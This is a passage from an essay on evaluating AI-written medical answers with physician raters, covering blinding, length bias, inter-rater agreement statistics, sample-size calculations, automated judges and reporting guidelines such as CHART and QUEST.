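Length alone could have given most of them away. The consultants' answers had a median of 359 characters, compared with 1,039 for Google's Bard, 1,926 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 2,600 for ChatGPT 4. The longest answer by a consultant had 1,135 characters and the shortest by ChatGPT 4 had 1,572, so a rater could have separated those two groups perfectly without reading a word. (The paper's abstract describes the character count as "matched", but the team only measured and compared it.)

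The consultants scored higher than every chatbot for medical adequacy, averaging 5.69 out of 6 against 5.20 for ChatGPT 4, the best of the three chatbots. Some of that lead may reflect loyalty to colleagues or doubts about chatbots. The differences between the chatbots are more trustworthy, because knowing that a chatbot wrote an answer can't explain why Bard averaged 4.24, almost a point below ChatGPT 4. A study can therefore compare chatbots fairly even if raters can tell whether a person or a machine wrote each answer.

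*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared ChatGPT with physicians on questions about medicines, is a similar case to *Urology consultants versus large language models*. All three evaluators could reliably pick out the AI's answers. The researchers call this "de facto unblinding" and suggest that the evaluators' own experience with chatbots may explain it.

Vollmer and colleagues had the same problem despite deleting the citations. They asked three surgeons whether each of 500 answers came from a model with access to the guideline, and 98.5% of the 1,498 guesses were right. The team concluded that blinding had failed and measured the effect of access with retrieval logs and an automatic judge instead of the surgeons' scores. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points out of 5 in the judge's scores and by 0.61 in the surgeons'. That agreement is reassuring, but the judge's scores tracked the surgeons'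 closely in general, so the judge could share their biases.

The surgeons may have recognised these answers because they were better. In the first round, raters saw each answer beside a model answer taken from the guideline, and a system that can search the guideline will naturally give answers closer to the model answer. Reformatting cannot hide that similarity without also hiding the improvement.

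Readers are worse at telling who wrote some other texts. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, they were right in 48 of 69 comparisons (70%). Members of the public in Shekar and colleagues' study were right only about half the time, although they rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5. GPT-3's answers were about as long as the doctors' (40 to 44 words on average, versus 47), so length was little help. The physicians in the study might have done better, but the paper doesn't report asking them to guess.

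### Testing the blinding

Clinical trials have the same problem, since a patient may work out from side effects whether a pill is real. Some trials therefore ask patients or staff to guess who received which treatment. The Bang index, introduced in 2004, turns these guesses into a number for each group:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses, including "don't know"

The blinding index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) give an absolute value of 0.2 as a strict cut-off for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but warn against relying too heavily on either.

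Suppose physicians rate 100 answers by a model and 100 by doctors, and then guess the source of each:

| True source | Guessed model | Guessed doctor | Don't know | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60 | 25 | 15 | (60 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.35 |
| Doctor | 50 | 30 | 20 | (30 − 50) ÷ 100 = −0.20 |

The raters tended to guess "model" whatever they read. They attributed half of the doctors' answers to a model and only 30% to a doctor (second row), so the first row alone overstates how well they recognised the model's answers. The two indices add up to 0.15, where 0 would mean that the guesses didn't depend on the true source and 2 would mean perfect recognition.

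Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. Of the 21 who had a sham version, 19 also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Almost everyone in both groups believed they had real acupuncture, so that belief can explain little of any difference between the groups.

The formula gives very different results for the studies above. The table also includes a trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues analysed, in which cardiologists guessed whether an initial interpretation came from AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist).

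| Who guessed, and about what | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urologists, consultants' answers | 99% | 1% | n/a | 0.98 |
| Urologists, chatbots' answers | 98% | 2% | n/a | 0.96 |
| Surgeons, answers with and without the guideline | 98.5% | 1.5% | n/a | 0.97 |
| Readers of student essays, in pairs | 70% | 30% | n/a | 0.39 |
| Public, doctors' answers | 50% | 50% | n/a | 0.00 |
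| Public, GPT-3's more accurate answers | 53% | 47% | n/a | 0.06 |
| Cardiologists, AI's interpretations | 32% | 25% | 43% | 0.07 |
| Cardiologists, sonographers' interpretations | 33% | 24% | 44% | 0.09 |

The cardiologists show that experts can be well blinded to whether AI did a piece of work. A brief, standardised interpretation probably offers fewer clues about its source than several paragraphs of advice.

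Many studies of AI text never ask raters to guess its source. Alalman and colleagues state that they did not assess whether their blinding worked. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most randomised medical trials don't measure the quality of their blinding either.

*Can AI Write MCQs?* asked raters to guess the source only after they had rated quality, so that thinking about the source would not influence the scores. This protects every score only if raters finish scoring all the texts before anyone mentions guessing. If they are asked after each text, they will be thinking about the source from the second text onwards.

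A high index means that raters could identify the source, but it doesn't prove that this changed their scores. One check would be to compare the scores of texts whose source raters guessed correctly with the scores of those they got wrong. The urology study would have too few wrong guesses for this, only about 16 of roughly 1,080. Even with more, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because raters who expect doctors to write better answers will attribute the best answers to doctors. Random labels avoid this problem because the quality of the text can't affect which label it gets.

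### Length as a clue and as a bias

An answer's length can affect its rating in two ways. Raters may infer from a long answer that a chatbot wrote it, then score it by their opinion of chatbots. The length itself may also impress or annoy them, whoever they think wrote the answer. Perfectly concealing the source would remove only the first effect.

In the Med-PaLM 2 study, Med-PaLM 2's answers were more than twice as long as the physicians'. The original Med-PaLM's answers were midway between the two, with a median of 565.5 characters. Raters who noticed that one writer's answers were consistently longer could probably have guessed that they came from the newest model.

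The hip replacement study shows that length and ratings can be closely related. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Alalman and colleagues asked five systems 26 questions based on a German guideline. The surgeons scored accuracy from 1 to 4 and comprehensiveness from 1 to 5.

| System | Average words | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 3.69 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 | 62.1 | 3.62 | 4.08 |
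| GPT-4o mini | 57.5 | 3.27 | 3.88 |
| Gemini Advanced | 40.0 | 3.08 | 3.38 |
| Consensus Premium | 32.4 | 2.54 | 3.04 |

The systems rank in the same order in all three columns. Better systems may simply write more, so Alalman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, adjusting for which system wrote them. Answers twice as long had 10.3 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating and 26.9 times the odds of a higher comprehensiveness rating. If an answer had an even chance of reaching a given accuracy score, one twice as long would have a 91% chance. These estimates are very uncertain (the first could plausibly be as low as 3.6 or as high as 29.7), but even the low end is a strong association.

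Longer answers should be more comprehensive, since they have room for more content. They also scored higher for accuracy, which is stranger because each added claim is another chance of error. If the surgeons had counted only errors, longer answers should have scored the same or worse. One explanation is a halo effect. Another is that the surgeons treated omissions as inaccuracies, which the form made easy by asking whether an answer "requires clarification". A third is that finding little information makes a system's answer both short and wrong. Alalman and colleagues caution that their analysis can't show that length causes higher ratings. Whatever the explanation, a reader who took these scores at face value would conclude that saying more makes an answer more accurate.

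Longer answers don't always get higher ratings. The urologists gave the consultants' short answers an average of 5.89 out of 6 for conciseness and the chatbots' about 4.4, and they also preferred the short answers for medical adequacy. But they had asked for conciseness on the rating form, they knew which answers were their colleagues', and the chatbots' answers were three to seven times as long. Whether raters see a long answer as thorough or padded probably depends on how long it is and which qualities they are told to value.

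### Making lengths equal

A study can ask the writers for answers of similar length. In the physician comparison that preceded its benchmark, the *Cancer-Myth* team used prompts that matched the length of the models' answers to that of the human ones. Length instructions have to apply to both the humans and the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, clinicians received an optional guide of 150 to 250 words, while the model had no word limit, so the lengths could still differ widely.

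Researchers can also control length when they design the texts. The evaluation of LLaMA-Clinic, an open model adapted for writing visit notes, was designed so that the model's notes and the physicians' were similar in length. This suits visit notes, which have an agreed purpose and format. An answer to a patient's question has no standard length, so any limit the researchers choose will suit some writers better than others.

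The third option is to leave the texts unchanged and adjust for length in the analysis. Vollmer and colleagues did this with the automatic judge's scores, and the estimated gain from access to the guideline fell from 0.64 to 0.48 points. Access had made the answers shorter, so if longer answers scored higher, adjusting for length should have increased the gain. The decrease suggests that longer answers scored slightly lower for accuracy, as we would expect if there were a trade-off. However, the difference between the two estimates is small enough to be chance.

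Adjusting ratings for length requires long and short texts from both the AI and the physicians. In the urology study, every consultant's answer was shorter than ChatGPT 4's shortest, so there are no data to support a statistical model's estimate of how raters would score a 2,000-character answer from a consultant.

An objection to all three remedies is that a longer answer can give more information. Suppose a question calls for ten pieces of information. A doctor covers five of them in 60 words, and a model covers nine in 180. If the researchers limit the model to 60 words, it may also cover only five, and the study will find the two equally complete. But a patient who read the original answers would have learned four more things from the model's. The limit may also make the model drop its most doubtful claims, which would make its answer more truthful but less informative. The study would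 then measure a different balance of truthfulness and informativeness from the one patients get.

The objection is right that a hospital should judge the text as the system actually writes it before giving it to patients. Matching the lengths tests whether a model chooses its content better than a doctor with the same amount of space. That matters too, because patients will read only so much. A study can report both comparisons, and readers should know if the model leads only when it has three times as many words.

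Researchers can also test the effect of length separately from content. An editor could shorten the model's answer from 180 words to 100 while keeping all nine pieces of information, or add 120 words of true but unnecessary text to the doctor's answer. If raters score the padded answer higher for completeness than the original, the increase is bias, because the padding added nothing the patient needed. The size of the increase would also show how much of the model's lead in an ordinary blinded comparison could come from length alone.

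## Who rates, with what evidence, and how far they agree

Hiding a text's source from physicians doesn't help them find its errors or omissions. For example, a model's discharge summary for a man who has had pneumonia might wrongly say that he is allergic to penicillin, and leave out that his kidney function fell during his stay and that he needs a blood test next week. A physician who reads the summary without the hospital record will probably give it full marks for accuracy and completeness, because nothing in it looks odd.

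| Problem in the text | What a rater needs to notice it |
|---|---|
| An invented fact about the patient | The patient's record |
| A false statement about medicine in general | Knowledge of the subject, or a reference work |
| A missing fact about the patient | The patient's record, and a view of which facts matter |
| Missing general advice, such as a warning sign | A list of needed content, or the experience to think of it |

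The materials raters receive can therefore change one score and not the other. Suppose a model's texts contain both invented patient facts and gaps in general advice. Raters who have the patient's record but no list of needed content will find more of the inventions, while raters who have the list but no record will find more of the gaps. Even if both groups work carefully, they could disagree about whether the model's main problem is truthfulness or completeness.

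The consent-form study showed that raters who have the record still need to check each statement against it. General health questions have no such record, so a reference list matters more. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* tested five chatbots on 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis. The researchers wrote a reference framework for each question, and clinicians used it to score the answers.

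### Choosing and preparing the raters

A specialist is more likely than a generalist to spot a false statement about an unusual drug. In the post-discharge study by Guan and colleagues, the largest gaps between physicians' ratings and the reference scores were mostly in cases that were complex or outside the physician's field.

Generalists may be better judges than specialists of what is missing, at least from texts that generalists will use. A family doctor taking over the pneumonia patient's care needs to know who will order the blood test, but a hospital specialist may take that for granted. The panel in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* could test this, because 16 hospital specialists, 13 general practitioners and two other health professionals each rated 30 summaries of discharge letters. The five experts in *Large language models show distinct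 multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* came from surgery, sports medicine, physiotherapy and radiology. Mixed panels are most useful when the researchers publish scores for each profession, because an average can hide consistent disagreement between professions.

Training helps raters apply a rating form in the same way. For *CQA-Eval*, also known as *LongQAEval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through a freelance website. They judged candidates' expertise partly through two pilot rounds, in which candidates had to explain any large disagreement with the others. The physicians then worked from a codebook with definitions and real examples. In *Four general‐purpose large language models*, three knee surgeons agreed on the criteria before scoring anything. This preparation makes scores more consistent but not necessarily more valid. For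 example, if the surgeons had agreed to lower the accuracy score for omissions, their scores would have been more consistent but would have mixed accuracy with completeness.

Limited time probably affects the two axes differently. A false claim is on the page, but a rater without a list of what the answer should include has to stop and think to notice an omission. Hurried raters may therefore overrate completeness more than accuracy. But when they have to check an answer against a long record, they may miss invented facts as easily as omissions. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study spent an average of four minutes on each answer, and the answers were only a paragraph or two long.

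Adding raters makes the average score more reliable. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between texts and not from differences between raters. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose a paper reports a reliability of 0.70 for the average of three raters. Solving 3*r* ÷ (1 + 2*r*) = 0.70 gives *r* ≈ 0.44 for one rater. A hospital that plans to have one physician review each text should expect the lower figure. To reach 0.90, it would need to average ratings from 12 physicians per text. Researchers can report either figure as an "intraclass correlation", so readers need to know which one a paper gives. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation, among other measures,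 to test a rating form for AI-written summaries of patient records.

Averaging ratings removes differences between raters but not errors they share. If none of the physicians has the patient's record, the average of a hundred ratings will still be an undeserved 5 for the invented penicillin allergy.

More raters per text also means fewer texts for the same effort. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a good compromise. Nine physicians all judged the answers to the same 200 questions, which shows how well they agree. For another 3,600 questions, two of the nine judged each answer, and a tenth physician also voted if they disagreed. The majority verdict became the reference label, so readers can't tell a 2–1 split from a unanimous vote unless the separate votes are published too.

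### Measuring agreement

Suppose two physicians each read the same 100 answers and flag those that contain a false claim. Each flags five, but only two answers are on both lists.

| | Second physician flags it | Second physician doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First physician flags it | 2 | 3 |
| First physician doesn't | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 of the 100 answers. That sounds excellent, but most of the agreement is about answers in which neither saw a problem. Researchers usually correct for the agreement that would arise by chance:

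Corrected agreement = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The widely used measures differ in how they define chance:

| Measure | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 90.5%, if each physician flagged five answers at random | 0.37 |
| Randolph's kappa | 50%, if each verdict were a coin toss | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 9.5%, from a formula designed for lopsided ratings | 0.93 |

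By common rules of thumb, agreement of 0.37 is only fair and 0.88 is very good, yet both figures describe the same ratings. The higher figures are useful for readers who want to know how often two physicians give the same verdict. Readers studying truthfulness need to know whether the physicians identify the same false answers, and here they mostly didn't. Of the eight answers that at least one physician flagged as false, both flagged only two. Publishing the four counts in the first table would let readers check this.

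Randolph's kappa can be high even when physicians flag answers at random. If each of the two physicians flagged five of 100 answers at random, they would still agree on about 90.5% of the answers, and kappa would be 0.81.

In the Med-PaLM 2 study, Singhal and colleagues had three physicians, from a pool of 15 in the US, the UK and India, rate each of the model's answers to 140 questions. Agreement was above 0.8 on ten of the 12 rating questions and above 0.6 on the other two, which covered missing important content and unnecessary content. The figures appear to be Randolph's kappas, since Bologna and colleagues cite the study as a reason for choosing that measure. If so, part of the difference may come from how often raters flagged each problem. Raters had found important content missing from about 15% of the original Med-PaLM's answers, and at that rate, random flags would give a Randolph's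 kappa of only 0.49.

The team didn't measure agreement for the 1,066 side-by-side comparisons, which are the study's stronger evidence for a trade-off.

Some teams use their own measures of agreement. Guan and colleagues describe their raters' reliability as high because, in about 75% of cases, scores were within one point of the reference scores. If this refers to the separate 0-to-3 scales, it is very weak evidence. When the reference score is 2, a rater who picked scores at random would be within one point of it 75% of the time.

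### Whole answers or single sentences

Bologna and colleagues tested whether physicians agree more when they judge one sentence at a time. They took 100 patient questions from *K-QA*, each with a physician's answer, and added answers by GPT-4 and a large Llama model. Three physicians scored each answer on correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. In one condition, they scored the answer as a whole. In the other, they scored up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, each highlighted in turn within the full answer.

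The table shows Randolph's kappa. The two figures for sentences come from two ways of combining the scores.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness by sentence and relevance by answer. Rating relevance by answer seems sound, since a sentence can be a useful part of an answer without addressing the question by itself. The evidence for rating correctness by sentence is weaker than it looks, because the higher agreement at that level may mostly reflect how few low scores the physicians gave. They scored nearly every sentence correct, with averages of 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1 for the three sources. At those rates, raters who placed their few low scores at random would already reach a kappa of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

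Agreement about risks was poor with both methods. A rater must decide which warnings an answer should have given, and two physicians can reasonably disagree. A checklist of risks might help, as Bologna and colleagues suggest.

The average scores are more revealing than the kappas:

| Correctness, out of 1 | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' answers | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
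| Llama | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The physicians' answers ranked last for correctness when raters scored whole answers, but first when they scored individual sentences. The physicians' answers were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters confused length with information or preferred the models' style. Raters may also have marked whole answers down for omissions, which they couldn't do when scoring a highlighted sentence for correctness. A reader who saw only the whole-answer scores would think the physicians wrote more false statements than the models, but the sentence scores don't support that.

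Rating by sentence took about 7 minutes 40 seconds per answer, almost twice as long as rating the whole answer. Scoring only three sentences took about as long as a whole-answer rating, and the results correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those from scoring six. Sampling three sentences works for comparing systems but is a poor way to find a dangerous answer. If one sentence out of eight is false, a random sample of three will include it only 37.5% of the time.

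### A ten-item form

A detailed form doesn't guarantee that raters agree. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) describes a form with ten items, including accuracy, completeness, safety and recognising uncertainty. Raters respond to each item on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark it as not applicable. To develop the form, the team drew on 69 publications and three rounds of comments from 23 experts.

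Fifteen Australian-trained doctors and pharmacists then tried the form on 250 items: replies to health questions on Reddit, AI-generated images and videos, answers to pharmacy questions, and letters between doctors. Depending on the type of material, two raters chose the same option only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. When the team merged the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%.

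Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that much of the variation was in how strongly raters felt rather than which side they took. That is partly right, but merging options raises agreement even between raters who choose at random, here from 20% to 36%. After merging, pairs of raters still gave different verdicts 20% to 41% of the time, including cases where only one thought the item applied. The team also reports values of 0.49 to 0.80 for Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. With the weights they used, two raters one point apart get 89% of the credit for full agreement.

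The raters probably disagreed partly because they had to imagine an expert's response and compare the text with it. Eight of the 15 were only "somewhat confident" that they could do this. Physicians who imagine different ideal answers will find different things missing. A shared reference answer would remove this source of disagreement, but any mistakes in it would affect every rater's judgments.

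### How many texts a study needs

A small increase in false content is hard to detect even if raters agree perfectly. To have an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of finding a difference between two percentages at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about this many answers from each system:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For the rise in incorrect or inappropriate content from 16.1% to 18.7% after Med-PaLM's tuning, this gives

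7.85 × (0.135 + 0.152) ÷ 0.026² ≈ 3,300.

With 140 answers per system, the study would have had only about a 9% chance of finding a significant difference if the true rates were exactly those percentages. The fall in missing content, from 47.2% to 15.1%, was large enough to detect with about 30 answers per system.

| Change in the share of answers with a problem | Answers needed per system |
|---|---|
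| 47.2% to 15.1% | 30 |
| 16% to 26% | 260 |
| 16% to 21% | 940 |
| 16.1% to 18.7% | 3,300 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |

A typical study with one or two hundred answers is therefore likely to detect a large gain in completeness but miss a small loss of truthfulness that came with it, and its readers may conclude that truthfulness did not fall. The last row shows that the problem gets worse as models improve, because detecting a rise in false answers from 2% to 3% takes thousands of ratings, even though it is a 50% increase.

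Studies of that size are expensive but possible. At four minutes per answer, one physician would need about 440 hours to rate 3,300 answers from each of two systems. At the $25 an hour that Bologna and colleagues paid, this would cost about $11,000, or $33,000 with three physicians per answer. Asking both systems the same questions can reduce the number of answers needed, because a paired analysis accounts for some questions being hard for any system.

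### Several ratings of one text

Rating more texts gives better evidence about a model than collecting extra ratings of the same texts. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynaecologists each rated the same 90 answers about human papillomavirus, producing 450 ratings. If an answer contains a serious error, several of the five will probably give it a low score, so their ratings are not five independent pieces of evidence about the model.

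The usual correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of raters per text and *r* is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same text. With *r* = 0.44, the 450 ratings are equivalent to 450 ÷ 2.76, or about 163, independent ones. Having a hundred gynaecologists rate each answer would raise this number only to about 200, because there would still be only 90 answers. An analysis that treats the 450 ratings as independent will make chance differences look significant.

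A mixed-effects model is a statistical model that deals with this by splitting each score into parts:

Score = system's average + question's difficulty + answer's own quality + rater's strictness + leftover variation

The researchers want to compare the systems' average scores. The statistical model treats the questions, answers and raters as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each varies. If a strict physician rated more of system B's answers, the model attributes the low scores partly to that physician. If all five raters give one answer low scores, the model treats this mainly as information about that answer. Scores that bunch at the top of the scale need a version of the model designed for ordered categories. With only three or five raters, no model can estimate well how much physicians in general differ.

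A simpler way to handle repeated ratings of the same answer is to keep them together when testing for significance, as Singhal and colleagues did. Each Med-PaLM 2 answer had three ratings, so for comparisons with sources that had only one rating per answer, they repeatedly drew one of the three at random. Cornelisse and colleagues instead pooled all raters' responses in a test that assumes independence, so four oncologists' ratings of ten letters counted as up to 40 observations per model. They describe their comparisons of models as exploratory.

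### When a study finds no significant difference

Cornelisse and colleagues found no significant differences between GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4.1's letters on any of the ten items. But with ten letters from each model, they could have reliably detected only a very large difference, so the letters may still have differed in quality.

A non-significant result can be compatible with both a large difference and no difference, as it was for Med-PaLM's incorrect content. Singhal and colleagues describe their later comparison on the same 140 questions as largely "underpowered".

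To show that a system that gives fuller answers is about as truthful as one that gives shorter answers, researchers have to decide in advance how large an increase in the share of answers with false content would matter, such as 3 percentage points. If the whole plausible range for the increase is below 3 points, they can say that the fuller system is not meaningfully worse. If both systems had false content in 16% of their answers, the study would need about 2,300 answers from each for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion.

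### Can automated judges replace physicians?

A language model can rate thousands of answers in hours, which would solve the problem of sample size if its ratings could replace physicians' ratings. Guan and colleagues argue that the two can diverge sharply. They compared two versions of their follow-up system, one using GPT-5 and one using Doubao-1.8. They report that the GPT-5 version scored 0.70 points higher when an automatic judge rated how much information the answers covered, but only 0.08 points higher when blinded physicians rated completeness.

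Those two numbers aren't comparable because the judge scored from 1 to 10 and the physicians from 0 to 3. As a share of each scale's range, the gaps are 7.8% and 2.7%, so the judge's gap is about three times as large, not nine. The same paper also gives the judge's scores as 8.02 and 7.05, which differ by 0.97 points rather than 0.70. Using that difference, the judge's gap would be about four times as large.

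| Underlying model | Automatic judge, 1 to 10 (400 cases) | Physicians' completeness, 0 to 3 (85 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.02 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.33 | 2.34 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 7.05 | 2.36 |
| Qwen-Max | 6.98 | 2.27 |

The rankings are nearly the same. Only DeepSeek and Doubao change places, and the physicians separated those two by 0.02 points.

The two scores also measure different things. The automatic judge, GPT-4-turbo, counted how many points from a working doctor's reply appeared in the system's answer. The blinded physicians rated those doctors' replies as less complete than the answers from any version of the system, so GPT-4-turbo was measuring overlap with an incomplete text. Guan and colleagues chose GPT-4-turbo because they considered it independent of the models it was judging, but OpenAI makes both it and GPT-5, so its scores may have been biased towards GPT-5's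 answers. The study therefore doesn't support their conclusion that automatic judges give higher scores for encyclopaedic coverage while physicians prefer concise advice.

A cleaner test has an automatic judge and physicians score the same answers on the same scale. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, includes such a test on 45 answers in each of three languages. Medical experts and the judge scored five criteria from 1 to 5. The concordance coefficient in the last column is 1 if the judge's scores match the experts' exactly, and it falls if the judge's scores scatter around the experts' or are consistently higher or lower.

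| | Experts' average | Judge's average | Judge within one point | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

The judge's scores appear to match the experts' well in Thai but hardly at all in Japanese. Its average score barely changed between languages, while the experts' average was 0.84 points higher in Japanese than in Thai. The judge may have missed real strengths in the Japanese answers, or the Japanese experts may have been more lenient. The Japanese experts' scores were also so close to the maximum that they left little variation for any judge to match. Without experts who can rate in more than one language, the study can't separate these explanations.

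In all three languages, the judge's average was further from the experts' on completeness than on agreement with clinical consensus, the criterion closest to truthfulness. Similarly, Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another on correctness and relevance, but less well on communicating risks. Automatic judges therefore seem weakest at deciding what is missing, which is also where physicians disagree most. DeLucia and colleagues showed that even when a judge and a physician both rate an answer incomplete, they often identify different omissions.

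A judge can still be very useful if physicians check a random sample of its work. Suppose it rates 3,300 answers from each of two systems, and physicians also rate 300 of the answers from each system. The researchers can use those 300 to estimate the judge's error and correct the rest of its scores. They have to do this separately for each system, because a judge that scores long answers too generously will overrate whichever system writes longer ones. A judge may do better than a hurried physician at checking every statement in a summary against a long record, since that task needs thoroughness more than clinical judgement.

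### What studies should disclose

Two widely used sets of guidance cover much of this. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a 12-item checklist that 531 researchers, clinicians, editors and others helped to develop. Huo and colleagues had reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date the team questioned the chatbot. Under CHART, researchers should identify the model and its version, describe how they wrote the prompts and evaluated the answers, define the reference standard, and report the sample size, analysis and availability of data. They should give the sample size as the number of independent *responses*, which would be 90, not 450, in the human papillomavirus study.

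*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies and proposes QUEST, a framework for planning an evaluation, carrying it out, settling disagreements and reviewing the scores. QUEST has 17 dimensions in five groups: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style, safety and harm, and trust and confidence.

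QUEST separates accuracy from comprehensiveness, but it also lists omission among the concepts related to accuracy, so a team following it closely could penalize the same omission under both. Averaging the dimensions can also obscure inaccuracy. The knee surgeons scored 13 dimensions from 1 to 5 and averaged the results, so an answer whose accuracy fell from 5 to 1 would lose only 0.31 points overall.

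A study can follow a reporting checklist and still measure truthfulness badly. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, followed the CHART checklist and reported its prompts, dates, reference standards, sample-size reasoning and statistics. Such reporting lets readers judge the methods, but in studies that depend on a patient record or a list of needed content, it can't make up for a missing record or a poor list.

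To let readers look for a trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, researchers also need to state whether raters had the record and a list of needed content, how long they spent on each text, how many rated it, and how often they agreed on each quality. Ideally, researchers would publish every individual rating too, so that anyone could recalculate the agreement, adjust for strict raters, and check whether a system's most complete answers also had the most errors. Of the 14 studies with expert ratings that Bologna and colleagues examined, four reported agreement and only one released its ratings.
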